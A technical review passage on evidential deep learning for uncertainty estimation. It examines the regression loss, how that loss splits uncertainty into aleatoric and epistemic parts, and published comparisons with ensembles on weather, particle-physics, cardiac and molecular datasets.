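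Papers use different letters for these parameters. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) writes $\mu_0$ and $\kappa$ for $\gamma$ and $\nu$. *EviDep* (2026), which applies the same loss to estimates of depression severity, writes $\delta$ and $\gamma$ for the same two parameters, so its $\gamma$ is Amini and colleagues' $\nu$.

Training requires the probability of the observed outcome $y$, but the network outputs a distribution over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. Averaging the Gaussian density of $y$ over all possible values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It has its centre at $\gamma$, a squared scale of $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$ and $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. Its negative logarithm is the main part of the loss:

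$$L^{\mathrm{NLL}}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\pi}{\nu}-\alpha\ln\Omega+\left(\alpha+\tfrac12\right)\ln\!\left((y-\gamma)^2\nu+\Omega\right)+\ln\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\frac12)},$$

with $\Omega=2\beta(1+\nu)$ and $\Gamma$ the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the worked example, the squared scale is 10/12 and there are six degrees of freedom. Such a distribution has a variance of (10/12) × 6/4 = 1.25, the same as the total of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. The loss is 0.87 if the forecast is exactly right and 2.93 if it is off by 2.

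Training with this loss can teach the network the total uncertainty, but not how to divide it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The network has four outputs, but a Student-t distribution has only three parameters, as *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) points out. For example, if $\gamma$ is fixed and $\alpha=3$, changing $\nu$ from 4 to 0.25 and $\beta$ from 2 to 0.5 leaves the Student-t distribution unchanged, so the loss is the same for every possible outcome. But the aleatoric variance falls from 1 to 0.25, and the epistemic variance rises from 0.25 to 1.

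Only the rest of the loss can choose between these two outputs. Amini and colleagues add a penalty on evidence in proportion to the error:

$$L=L^{\mathrm{NLL}}+\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

With an error of 2, the penalty is $22\lambda$ for the output with $\nu=4$ and $7\lambda$ for the one with $\nu=0.25$. Both outputs fit the data equally well, but the penalty favours the one with the larger epistemic share, by an amount that depends on the loss weight $\lambda$. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites an analysis by Meinert and colleagues in which the loss has a degenerate optimum.

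The penalty also depends on the units. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every error, and so the penalty, by 1.8, but only adds a constant to the likelihood part. A value of $\lambda$ that suits one scale will not suit another unless the modeller first standardises the data.

A more basic objection is that when the outcome is noisy, even the best possible forecast will often be wrong, so the penalty will push the evidence down however many training cases there are. A reviewer of *Deep Evidential Regression* was concerned that this mixes up aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Amini and colleagues replied with an experiment on artificial data that were noisiest in the middle of the training range, in which the network did separate the two. However, they replaced the absolute error in the penalty with a standardised one, so the result does not show that the usual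 penalty separates them. They also agreed that their method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and relied on their experiments to show that it usually occurs.

*Evidential Deep Learning* explains this loss incorrectly, which could mislead a reader who wants to reproduce it. It sets the normal-inverse-gamma density equal to the Student-t density, although the first is a function of the unknown $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ and the second is a function of the outcome $y$, obtained by averaging over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. It then describes the loss as the negative logarithm of the normal-inverse-gamma density. The printed loss formula is the correct Student-t one, so the error in the explanation gives no reason to doubt the results.

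The paper also wrongly calls the regression penalty a "KL term". Amini and colleagues considered a Kullback–Leibler penalty like the one for classification and rejected it. The divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined, because the formula involves either division by zero or the gamma function at zero. They also tried a reference distribution with a small amount of evidence $\epsilon$, but the results were so sensitive to $\epsilon$ that no penalty weight had the desired effect. The classification penalty can also exclude the evidence for the correct class, whereas the regression penalty applies to all the evidence because a numerical forecast has no separate evidence for each possible outcome.

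### What each method costs

A deep ensemble or a cross-validation ensemble with $M$ members requires $M$ training runs, $M$ stored sets of weights and $M$ forward passes per prediction. Monte Carlo dropout requires one training run and one set of weights, but $T$ forward passes per prediction. An evidential network requires one of each.

Amini and colleagues measured the difference on networks that estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. They ran the members of each ensemble in parallel:

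| Method | Members or runs | Weights (millions) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 1 | 7.8 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5 | 7.8 | 0.031 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50 | 7.8 | 0.107 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 39.2 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 50 | 392.3 | 0.112 |

The evidential network's three additional outputs add only 119 weights to 7.8 million. Dropout saves memory but not necessarily time. With five runs, it took three times as long as a deep ensemble of five, which Amini and colleagues attribute to applying the random masks. The time more than tripled between 5 runs and 50, although Gal and Ghahramani had expected parallel runs to take no longer than a single one.

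A difference of a few hundredths of a second is irrelevant for an hourly forecast of precipitation type. But Schreck and colleagues' regression networks, which estimate the exchange of heat and momentum between the ground and the air, are meant to replace a component of weather and climate models. Such a model would run the network for every grid cell at every time step, so a fourfold difference in prediction time would add up.

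The saving in training is less certain. Training an evidential network with a known $\lambda$ takes one run, but finding a good $\lambda$ takes more. A modeller who tries five values trains five networks, as many as in a default deep ensemble.

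## The direct comparison on weather data

An ensemble's extra computation is justified only if it gives better forecasts or more trustworthy uncertainties. In *Evidential Deep Learning*, Schreck and colleagues test this on one classification task and one regression task. The evidential network did about as well as an ensemble at predicting precipitation type, with little tuning. When it predicted the exchange of heat and momentum between ground and air, its calibration depended heavily on the loss weight, and it divided the uncertainty in almost the opposite way from the ensemble. The preprint and the journal version differ in wording and in some methods, and these differences affect how far to trust each result.

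### The precipitation data

Each case covers one hour and one 13-kilometre grid cell of the Rapid Refresh, a weather model run by the US agency NOAA. Profiles of temperature, dewpoint and two wind components, with a value every 250 metres, provide 84 inputs. The profiles come from the model's analyses, which estimate the current state of the atmosphere, rather than from its forecasts.

The outcomes come from mPING, a NOAA project in which members of the public report the weather where they are. If a cell has several reports in the same hour, the most common type becomes the label, so six reports of sleet and five of snow count the same as eleven of sleet. This simplifies training but loses a rare chance to check the aleatoric uncertainty, which should roughly measure the disagreement among reports from the same cell.

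Some of the weather reports used as labels were clearly wrong. Schreck and colleagues checked the labels after their first networks gave some probability to frozen precipitation even when the air near the ground was well above freezing. They found reports of sleet and freezing rain in profiles without the necessary warm layer, and others from places where radar showed no precipitation. They removed snow, sleet and freezing rain reported at surface wet-bulb temperatures above 3 °C, and rain reported below −3 °C. The wet-bulb temperature is the temperature air reaches when water evaporates into it. The filter does not remove wet snow reported as sleet at around 0 °C.

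The development data are reports from January 2015 to mid-2020, with 90% of the days used for training and 10% for validation. Splitting by day keeps reports from the same afternoon in the same set. The test data run from July 2020 to June 2022 and are about half the size of the training data.

Sleet and freezing rain are rare, so Schreck and colleagues duplicated some of those cases and gave them more weight in the loss. For each type of network, they used an automatic search to find the amounts of duplication and weighting that gave the highest macro-F1. This score is high when a network finds each precipitation type without too many false alarms, and it counts all four types equally. They acknowledge in the preprint that this improved results for sleet and freezing rain but made them somewhat worse for rain and snow.

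This balancing also affects calibration. If sleet occurs in 5% of similar cases and each sleet case counts ten times, a network that fits the weighted data perfectly will give sleet a probability of about 34%. Both types of network went through this search, so the comparison is not obviously unfair. But the search could produce different weights for each type, and these might account for a small difference in calibration.

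### Accuracy on precipitation type

The journal version compares the evidential network with a single deterministic network on attributes diagrams, which are reliability diagrams with added lines for climatology. Their curves are similar. The evidential network did slightly better on rain and snow, and the deterministic one did marginally better on sleet and freezing rain. Both somewhat overestimated the probability of sleet at high forecast probabilities.

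The sleet problem was more severe in the preprint, where the comparison was with Monte Carlo dropout. For both methods, sleet became less frequent as its forecast probability rose beyond a certain point. Schreck and colleagues suspect mislabelled wet snow, which would affect both methods in the same way.

These diagrams are good evidence that the evidential network's average probabilities are about as well calibrated as those of an ordinary classifier. This is not very surprising, because most of the evidential loss is the squared error of the average forecast. That is a proper score, so training rewards accurate probabilities regardless of the amount of evidence. This explanation also fits the report by Schreck and colleagues that choosing the network on its F1 score alone was enough to give good calibration. The F1 score depends only on which type the network picks, so the calibration must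 have come from the loss.

An earlier test by the same group gave a similar result. Gagne, Schreck and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Uncertainty in Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, trained an evidential network and a standard one to recognise severe storms in high-resolution weather simulations. Both had two hidden layers of 100 units and were tested on five years left out of training. Their Brier scores were almost identical, at 0.0180 for the evidential network and 0.0179 for the standard one. The evidential network was slightly worse at ranking storms. Its AUROC, the chance that a severe storm gets a higher probability than a non-severe one, was 0.958, against 0.966 for the standard network.

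That test gives little evidence about the evidential penalty at full strength. The penalty's weight was set to rise over 50 epochs, but the listed training lasted only 30, so the weight would have reached 0.6. Gagne and colleagues also listed the quality of the epistemic estimate as an open problem, and the precipitation study only partly solves it.

### The discard test

Schreck and colleagues rely mainly on the discard test to check whether the evidential network's uncertainty is higher for its less accurate forecasts, which good average probabilities do not show. They rank the network's forecasts by $u$, the share of belief that it assigns to no outcome, and compare the resulting curves with those of the 20-member cross-validation ensemble. The curves are similar, and the evidential network has a slightly better discard improvement score for most precipitation types.

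That lead means little, because the score compares only the first and last errors. A network whose Brier score falls from 0.10 to 0.01 gets a higher improvement score than one whose Brier score falls from 0.08 to 0.01, even though the second starts out more accurate and ends equally accurate.

The study follows the evaluation methods of Haynes and colleagues. They pair the score with a monotonicity fraction, which is the share of steps at which the error falls.

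The two versions also use different scores, which matters more. In the preprint, the curves show the Brier *skill* score, and the ensemble comes from Monte Carlo dropout. Skill rose steadily for rain and snow as the uncertain cases were removed. For freezing rain, the evidential network had positive skill only on the 15% or so of cases with the lowest uncertainty, and the dropout ensemble did worse. For sleet, skill rose and fell, which Schreck and colleagues took as a sign of poor calibration. In the journal version, they plot the plain Brier score instead and describe the uncertainty as reasonably well calibrated for all four precipitation types.

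The plain Brier score for a rare precipitation type can fall even when the network has no skill. Suppose freezing rain makes up 10% of all cases but only 1% of the half with the lowest uncertainty, which is mostly ordinary rain and snow. A network that forecasts a 2% chance of freezing rain throughout that half has a Brier score of 0.0100, far below the 0.09 for climatology over all cases. But a constant forecast of 1% would score 0.0099 on the same half, so the network has no skill at telling which of those cases will be freezing rain. The networks may have improved between the versions, but a falling Brier score is not enough to show it for sleet and freezing rain.

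The results for rain are more convincing, because skill rose there too. Schreck and colleagues estimate that a forecasting service aiming for a Brier score of 0.02 could process about 90% of the rain cases automatically and send the rest to a person. Because 0.02 is an average, however, it would allow one completely wrong forecast in fifty if all the others were perfect.

The preprint also checks calibration more directly by plotting the Brier score against the standard deviation of each forecast. Both methods looked slightly overdispersive in their aleatoric part and underdispersive in their epistemic part. But the Brier score is a squared error, so it should be compared with the variance. A perfectly calibrated 50% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it would look overdispersive on this plot. Even if the plot used the variance, the epistemic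 part should be smaller than the whole error, so it would be expected to look underdispersive. We can therefore learn little about either method from these results.

### A storm from the training period

To show how a forecaster might use the network, Schreck and colleagues mapped its output for a severe winter storm over the central United States on 17 December 2016. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest where one precipitation type changed to another, as a meteorologist would expect.

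The date falls in the development period, so there is a 90% chance that the network trained on reports from that day. The map is therefore an illustration and cannot count as a test. It is least informative about epistemic uncertainty, which should be low for weather the network has already seen.

The two versions also differ on where that uncertainty was highest. In the preprint, it peaks along the line between rain and freezing rain, and $u$ reaches 1 in a small area from northern Georgia to southern Kentucky. In the journal version, it peaks in the centre of the freezing-rain region. Schreck and colleagues attribute the peak to the difficulty of telling rain from freezing rain in the preprint, and to an uncommon temperature profile in the journal version. Both explanations are sensible and may be right for their respective networks. Still, if the epistemic map for one storm can change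 this much between versions of a study, a forecaster would want to know how much it changes when the same network is retrained from different starting weights. An ensemble of evidential networks would show this, but it would lose the saving in computation that makes the method attractive.

Where $u$ is 1, all four types are equally likely, but a map of the most likely type still shows one of them, so the uncertainty map should appear beside it.

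Physical checks gave some support to $u$. Schreck and colleagues averaged the temperature profiles of the most certain sleet forecasts. The average profile for forecasts with the lowest $u$ was below freezing at the ground, as sleet usually requires. The average for forecasts with the lowest total variance was above freezing there, for both the evidential network and the dropout ensemble. The forecasts with the lowest $u$ were therefore more typical of sleet, which is evidence about how well $u$ ranks forecasts but not about the size of the uncertainty.

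### Dropout rate and loss weight for precipitation type

Schreck and colleagues report that neither the dropout rate nor the loss weight made much difference for precipitation type, but they published more evidence about the dropout rate.

The preprint's supplement plots the PIT deviation against the deterministic network's dropout rate for each precipitation type. The curves reach their minimum at different rates, so no single rate is best for all four types. Averaging the Brier skill score over the steps of the discard test and over the types gives a slightly lower best rate, apparently just under 0.8. The discard curves changed little. Tuning the rate for calibration made the results worse for rain and snow and better for sleet and freezing rain.

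The PIT deviation may be misleading here because a yes-or-no outcome gives the forecast's cumulative distribution only two steps. If the chance of sleet is 30%, the PIT value is 0.7 when there is no sleet and 1 when there is. Even for perfect forecasts, these values are not spread evenly between 0 and 1 unless the analyst randomizes them within each step. The skill score is the safer measure, and it also suggests a limited effect.

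Schreck and colleagues write in one sentence of the preprint that the weight on the evidential penalty can adjust calibration to some extent, and they mark the results "not shown". In the journal version they repeat that its influence is limited. This may well be true for these data, but without the results a reader cannot tell how wide a range of weights they tried, or whether they judged calibration by the average probabilities or by the evidence. The average probabilities could stay calibrated while the evidence, and therefore $u$, changed a great deal.

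### The flux task

The regression data come from a measuring tower on flat farmland at Cabauw in the Netherlands. The networks estimate three quantities. Friction velocity measures how strongly the ground drags on the wind. The sensible heat flux is the heat that moving air carries between the ground and the atmosphere, and the latent heat flux is the heat that evaporated water carries. The networks have only four inputs: the wind speed at ten metres, the differences in temperature and in humidity near the ground, and the bulk Richardson number, which compares the stabilising effect of temperature layers with the turbulence that wind produces.

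The versions split these data differently. In the preprint, Schreck and colleagues assign days at random to training, validation and testing, so a test day may sit between two training days with much the same weather and soil. In the journal version, they hold out the whole of 2015 and 2016 for testing and use eleven years for training and two for validation. This is a harder and more realistic test. (The journal's table dates the data from 2003 to 2016, but the fifteen years in the split fit the 2003–2017 given in its text.)

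The ensemble for this task is Gaussian, so each member outputs a variance as well as a mean. The study therefore does not show how an ensemble of strictly deterministic networks, which each output a single number, would perform. Most of the Gaussian ensemble's uncertainty came from the members' own variances, so an ensemble without them would probably have been far too confident.

### Calibration depends on the loss weight

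Calibration was much more sensitive to the loss weight $\lambda$ for the fluxes than for precipitation type, where Schreck and colleagues had little need to adjust it. For the fluxes, they first trained one evidential network for all three quantities and plotted its PITD skill score against $\lambda$. Each quantity had its best score at a different value of $\lambda$, and none came close to a perfect score of 1. They therefore trained a separate network for each quantity, which changed the best values of $\lambda$.

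This is unsurprising, because a quantity that is harder to predict has larger errors and so gets a larger penalty at the same $\lambda$. Three quantities predicted by one network also share most of its weights, so a weight change that improves the predicted evidence for one can worsen it for another. Three networks are still far fewer than twenty, but the reduction is smaller than a comparison of one network with twenty suggests.

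Changing $\lambda$ affected the central forecasts much less than it affected the uncertainties. Schreck and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the network's design with $\lambda$ fixed and then tuning $\lambda$, which avoids searching over both at once. This procedure still requires validation data that resemble the cases the network will face.

After tuning, the evidential networks and the cross-validation ensemble had similar reliability curves, but the ensemble's forecasts of latent heat were less sharp and less closely correlated with the observations. On the spread–skill diagrams, the evidential networks' total uncertainty matched the error for more than half of the test data, where both were small. At larger uncertainties, the error for sensible and latent heat levelled off while the predicted uncertainty kept rising, so the predicted uncertainty was too large. Forecasts of friction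 velocity, the easiest of the three to predict, were the best calibrated.

Schreck and colleagues conclude that the evidential networks' total uncertainty was well calibrated for all three quantities and the ensemble's only for sensible heat. But the evidential network's PIT histogram for sensible heat has a pronounced hump on the left and a smaller one on the right, which they interpret as too many observations near or beyond the tails of the forecasts. Sensible heat is therefore the quantity on which the ensemble did best and the evidential network did worst. The preprint's standard requires both a flat histogram and a one-to-one spread–skill relation, so the evidential network does not meet it for sensible heat.

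The evidential networks also had an advantage in tuning. Schreck and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each quantity to make the PIT histogram as flat as possible, but the Gaussian loss has no such setting. The simplest equivalent would be to multiply the ensemble's spread by a constant fitted to the validation data, such as 1.3 if its errors are typically 1.3 times its spread. This step alone might make an underdispersive ensemble as well calibrated as the evidential networks. Schreck and colleagues instead suggest adding a term to the ensemble's loss in future work to widen its spread.

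The dropout rate also mattered more for the fluxes than for precipitation type. In the preprint's supplement, the PIT deviation varies with the rate similarly for the cross-validation and deep ensembles, except that the deep ensemble does best at lower rates for friction velocity. For Monte Carlo dropout, Schreck and colleagues took the best member of a trained ensemble and ran it with the best rate from this sweep. This version of dropout takes little storage but requires training the ensemble first.

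### Opposite divisions of the uncertainty

The two methods differ most in how they divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Most of it was epistemic for the evidential networks and aleatoric for the Gaussian ensemble. Both were trained on the same measurements, so the two splits cannot both correctly indicate how much more data would help.

Schreck and colleagues suggest that the evidential network has more degrees of freedom and that the ensemble is more strongly regularised, or constrained in what it can learn. A simpler explanation follows from the formulas. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, the imagined number of observations, so $\nu$ must be below 1 wherever the epistemic part is larger. There, the network's output implies that it has learned less than one observation's worth about the average flux, which is hard to believe given eleven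 years of measurements at one site and only four inputs. The ensemble's estimate, that most of the error comes from turbulence and other variation that four inputs cannot capture, is more plausible.

The penalty on evidence pushes the evidential network in this direction because turbulence makes errors unavoidable. Schreck and colleagues speculate that stronger regularisation might reduce the epistemic part. If that means a larger $\lambda$, it would probably increase the epistemic part instead, and they also warn that too large a $\lambda$ inflates the uncertainty.

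The daily cycle shows the same problem. Epistemic uncertainty was low at night and rose faster than aleatoric uncertainty during the day, when sunlight heats the ground and stirs up the air. Schreck and colleagues find this reassuring, because turbulence is harder to model by day. It is reassuring about total uncertainty, but a shortage of examples can hardly explain the rise in epistemic uncertainty, because the training data contain about as many middays as midnights. Larger, noisier fluxes during the day can explain it.

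The pattern is also sensitive to $\lambda$. In the preprint, latent heat has a higher uncertainty than sensible heat, which fits the more complicated physics of evaporation, but Schreck and colleagues note that a fairly small change in $\lambda$ can reverse the order. In the journal version, they warn that small changes in $\lambda$ could alter how the epistemic part grows relative to the aleatoric part. Someone who used the epistemic part to decide where to build the next measuring tower would therefore be relying heavily on the value of $\lambda$, which was chosen to flatten a histogram.

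The choice of ensemble also affects the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, though less drastically. In the preprint's supplement, the aleatoric part dominates in most ensembles, but both parts contribute when Monte Carlo dropout starts from the best member of the cross-validation ensemble.

### Unrealistic values and the cost of tuning

Even the calibrated evidential networks occasionally gave unrealistic uncertainties. The clearest case is friction velocity, where the distribution of epistemic uncertainty has a small extra hump at its highest values. The hump has no physical explanation, and friction velocity was the easiest quantity to predict. Schreck and colleagues also found that other network designs with similar overall calibration gave different uncertainties at the extremes.

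This matters because users act on the extremes. In the discard test, removing the most uncertain cases lowered the error for all three fluxes, so ranking cases by uncertainty is useful on average. But two equally well-calibrated networks could reject different cases, or a different number of cases at the same threshold. A weather model that calls the network millions of times will also encounter the rare bad values, and must have a rule for handling them.

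In a January 2024 conference abstract, the group reported "a significant reduction in computational expenses" compared with ensembles. This is clearly right for making predictions, but less clear for development. According to the journal version, the search for good settings takes around 10 hours on graphics processors for a network with one output quantity, and over 75 hours for a more complex evidential network with several. Three searches of 10 hours would take less time than one of 75, so separate networks may be faster to tune as well as better calibrated. The comparison lacks a matching total for the ensemble, including the search for its settings and the training of all 20 members.

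### Ensemble size and other differences between the versions

| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout runs | 100 | 20 |
| Ensemble in the precipitation discard test | Monte Carlo dropout | Cross-validation |
| Score in that test | Brier skill score | Brier score |
| Test data for the fluxes | Random days | Two whole years |
| Ensemble size needed | May grow with the number of classes | 20 comparable with larger ensembles |
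| Verdict on precipitation type | Evidential network preferred | Methods comparable |
| Uncertainty after a shift in the data | Will be too small | May be too small |

In the preprint, Schreck and colleagues preferred the evidential network because it gave very similar results without an ensemble. They did not claim that its uncertainties were better. In the journal version, they no longer state a preference and conclude that evidential networks offer comparable probabilities and more insight into the sources of uncertainty. The evidence supports this milder wording, at least for the probabilities.

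Schreck and colleagues explain that they chose 20 ensemble members because larger ensembles characterised the uncertainty about equally well. They then reduced the dropout runs from 100 to 20 for a fair comparison. They don't say which larger sizes they tried or how the results compared, and the preprint's supplement has no sweep over ensemble size. Their observation is believable for a small network and four precipitation types, but it doesn't show whether 10 or even 5 members would have been enough, which would be more useful to modellers trying to limit computation.

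The preprint's suggestion that more classes may require more members is also untested. For any single class, 20 members estimate the average and the spread equally well whether there are four classes or forty. More members might help with rare combinations, such as two unlikely classes whose probabilities rise together, but the discard test would not detect the difference.

The last row of the table covers the most practical problem: the precipitation networks learned from analyses, but a road forecaster who needs tomorrow's precipitation type would have to give them a forecast, which has its own errors. The inputs contain no information about those errors, so Schreck and colleagues expect the network's uncertainties to be too small. An ensemble trained on the same analyses would also lack this information, though its members might disagree more on unfamiliar profiles. The study does not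 test either method on forecasts. Its test cases come from later winters in the same reporting project and from other years at the same tower, so they are a weak test of whether epistemic uncertainty is useful.

### Software and later work

Schreck and colleagues published their tools as *MILES GUESS*, a package from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR). It provides evidential networks for the neural network libraries Keras and PyTorch, and supports Monte Carlo dropout. They also describe tools for PIT histograms, spread–error diagrams and coverage curves. They have archived the datasets and trained weights, so other researchers could run the missing sweep over ensemble size or rescale the Gaussian ensemble without collecting new data.

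Precipitation type remains the main use. *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) presents a new evidential network that outputs the probability of each type and the epistemic uncertainty. It was trained on quality-controlled, curated mPING reports, which addresses the data problem that neither an ensemble nor an evidential loss could fix in the earlier study.

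## Comparisons in physics, chemistry, medicine and language models

Classification tests in other fields favour ensembles more clearly than the weather study by Schreck and colleagues did. In each of five tasks from particle physics and cardiology, an ensemble of ordinary networks was better calibrated than an evidential network, and in four it was also more accurate. The regression results, mostly from chemistry, are much more mixed. Members of some chemistry ensembles output a single number, and one study left the members' disagreement out of its calibration scores. These comparisons therefore partly reflect how the researchers built and scored their ensembles.

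### Particle images and heart scans

A liquid argon time projection chamber records the paths of particles through liquid argon as three-dimensional images. Koh, Mishra and Terao (2023), in *Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Quantification for LArTPC Reconstruction*, trained networks on 80,000 simulated images from such a chamber and tested them on 18,000 more. The networks had to identify a lone particle as a photon, electron, muon, pion or proton, identify each of several particles in one image, and sort every lit point of an image into categories such as tracks and showers (segmentation).

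Koh and colleagues built two kinds of five-member ensemble, a deep ensemble and one with bagging. They trained evidential networks with the squared-error loss that Sensoy and colleagues chose, and with two alternatives based on the log-likelihood.

| Method | Lone particle: accuracy | ECE | Several particles: accuracy | ECE | Segmentation: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 86.6% | 15.55% | 96.0% | 1.53% | 98.2% | 0.59% |
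| Deep ensemble of 5 | 88.4% | 5.02% | 96.4% | 0.56% | 98.4% | 0.09% |
| Bagged ensemble of 5 | 90.1% | 4.35% | 96.4% | 0.51% | 98.4% | 0.10% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.3% | 8.35% | – | – | 98.2% | 0.41% |
| Evidential, squared error | 87.5% | 7.36% | 96.0% | 1.40% | 98.1% | 4.70% |
| Evidential, marginal likelihood | 86.2% | 10.36% | 96.0% | 1.13% | 98.0% | 2.37% |
| Evidential, expected log-likelihood | 82.5% | 14.49% | 92.2% | 4.15% | 98.2% | 2.59% |

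The ensembles had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error on all three tasks. Their lead was largest on lone particles, the hardest task. With 18,000 test images, the random choice of images would shift accuracy on that task by only about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to explain the lead. But Koh and colleagues trained each single-network model five times and built each ensemble only once, so we don't know how much an ensemble's scores would change with a new set of members.

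Bagging did best on single particles, although Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that it made their ensembles worse. Each bagged member here is still trained on about 50,000 different images, which may be enough for the extra variety among members to outweigh the lost data.

Segmentation is the only task on which the evidential networks appeared to have an advantage, but their AUROC did not confirm it. Koh and colleagues measured the gap between the entropies of right and wrong answers with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of values has to move to match the other. It was about 1.0 for the evidential networks and 0.52 for the ensembles. The AUROC, which measures how reliably wrong answers get a higher uncertainty than right ones, was between 0.948 and 0.953 for the evidential networks, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.954 and the ensembles' 0.962.

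The two measures can disagree because the distance depends on the scale of the entropies. Suppose two right answers have entropies of 0.1 and 0.3, and two wrong answers have entropies of 0.2 and 0.4. The distance is 0.1 and the AUROC is 0.75. Tripling all four entropies triples the distance but leaves the AUROC at 0.75.

The evidential networks' segmentation probabilities were also worse calibrated than a single ordinary network's, by a factor of at least four. This may not hold for the full method of Sensoy and colleagues, because the losses, as Koh and colleagues write them, do not penalize evidence for wrong classes.

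Dawood, Ruijsink and colleagues (2024) used far less data in *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks*. They trained networks to detect faulty images in heart scans of 910 patients, and to diagnose one of four heart conditions, or none, in a public set of 150 patients. They trained each kind of network ten times and averaged the ten ordinary networks to form an ensemble. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. The overconfidence error counts only predictions whose confidence exceeds their accuracy.

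| Method | Faulty images: balanced accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | Diagnosis: balanced accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 65% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 74% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 69% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Evidential network | 71% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 74% | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The evidential network's two-point lead in accuracy on faulty images is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The test set was a tenth of the data, or about 91 patients, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about five points. The ensemble's lead in calibration on the same task is more substantial.

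On diagnosis, the ensemble and the evidential network had almost the same ECE, but nearly all of the evidential network's calibration error was overconfidence, while nearly all of the ensemble's was underconfidence. Averaging the forecasts of several networks tends to produce underconfidence. A doctor would probably prefer the ensemble, because a confident wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than a hesitant right one. Dawood and colleagues likewise suggest that the overconfidence error may be a better measure than the ECE for high-risk medical uses.

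Other single networks did better than the evidential one. A *latent discriminant* network, which compares each scan with learned prototypes, had an ECE of 0.14 on faulty images and 0.12 on diagnosis, both lower than the ensemble's. An ordinary network with an extra loss term for miscalibration matched the ensemble's 80% accuracy on diagnosis, with an ECE of 0.13. On these data, both look like better choices than the evidential method for a hospital that can run only one network.

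### Molecular properties

The results are less favourable to ensembles when the networks predict numbers. Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, compared five-member deep ensembles with a single evidential network on eight sets of molecules. The errors below are in units of the standard deviation of the training values, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. Coverage is for 90% intervals.

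| Property | Training molecules | RMSE, ensemble | RMSE, evidential | Coverage, ensemble | Coverage, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-cell efficiency (HOPV) | 272 | 1.44 | 0.85 | 34% | 79% |
| Hydration energy (FreeSolv) | 513 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 66% | 73% |
| Solubility in water (ESOL) | 902 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 36% | 81% |
| Inhibition of the enzyme BACE1 | 1,210 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 48% | 73% |
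| Inhibition of the enzyme CDK2 | 1,648 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 59% | 53% |
| Lipophilicity | 3,360 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 66% | 67% |
| Blocking of the heart channel hERG | 6,690 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 54% | 52% |
| Acidity (pKa) | 6,996 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 84% | 41% |

The ensembles were more accurate on five of the eight datasets, with errors 6% to 29% lower. Gruich and colleagues associate the larger gains with datasets that are large and smooth, where "smooth" means that similar molecules have similar properties. This is only roughly right, since one of the larger gains came on the solubility dataset, which has just 902 training molecules.

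The most striking result is the ensemble's error on solar-cell efficiency, which was 69% higher than the evidential network's. Gruich and colleagues say the training set was too small to train the five members reliably. But the ensemble's error of 1.44 is far worse than that of always predicting the average efficiency. Averaging the members' predictions cannot have caused this, because the squared error of an average prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the members. The members must therefore have been at least as bad on average. Monte Carlo dropout reached an error of 0.83 on the same data, so 272 molecules were enough to train an ordinary network to about the evidential network's accuracy. The ensemble's high error is better evidence of a problem in training these particular members than of a general weakness in small ensembles.

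Something similar happened with acidity, the largest of the eight sets. One of the ensemble's five repetitions had an error of 1.21, while the other four ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Without the bad repetition, the ensemble's average error would be about 0.56, slightly better than the evidential network's 0.59. A modeller would normally notice such a failure on the validation data and retrain or drop the faulty members. However, the evidential network was more stable across repetitions on most sets, which is useful to a chemist who trains a model only once.

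Neither the evidential network nor Monte Carlo dropout gave trustworthy intervals. Gruich and colleagues also trained the evidential network on eight further data sets, and across all sixteen its 90% intervals contained between 41% and 91% of the measured values. Coverage was below 80% on thirteen sets. It was near 90% on only two, atomization energy and toxicity to cancer cells, where the network's errors were 0.86 and 0.97. Its forecasts on those two sets were not much better than the average of the training values, so its calibration there was close to that of a climatological forecaster. Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs had lower coverage, between 9% and 72%.

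The evidential network's coverage was closer to 90% than the ensemble's on five of the eight shared sets. However, Gruich and colleagues trained the ensemble members to minimise squared error, so each member presumably output a single number and the intervals came only from disagreement between members. Such intervals are usually too narrow. An ensemble whose members also predicted a variance would have been a fairer comparison.

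Gruich and colleagues also have a stake in evidential networks, because they propose a method that builds on them, and this makes their reports of ensembles doing better more credible. The method corrects each prediction with the measured values of up to 50 similar training molecules, and makes a larger correction where the epistemic variance is high. It lowered the evidential network's error on 14 of the 16 sets, by a median of 19.4% across the benchmark.

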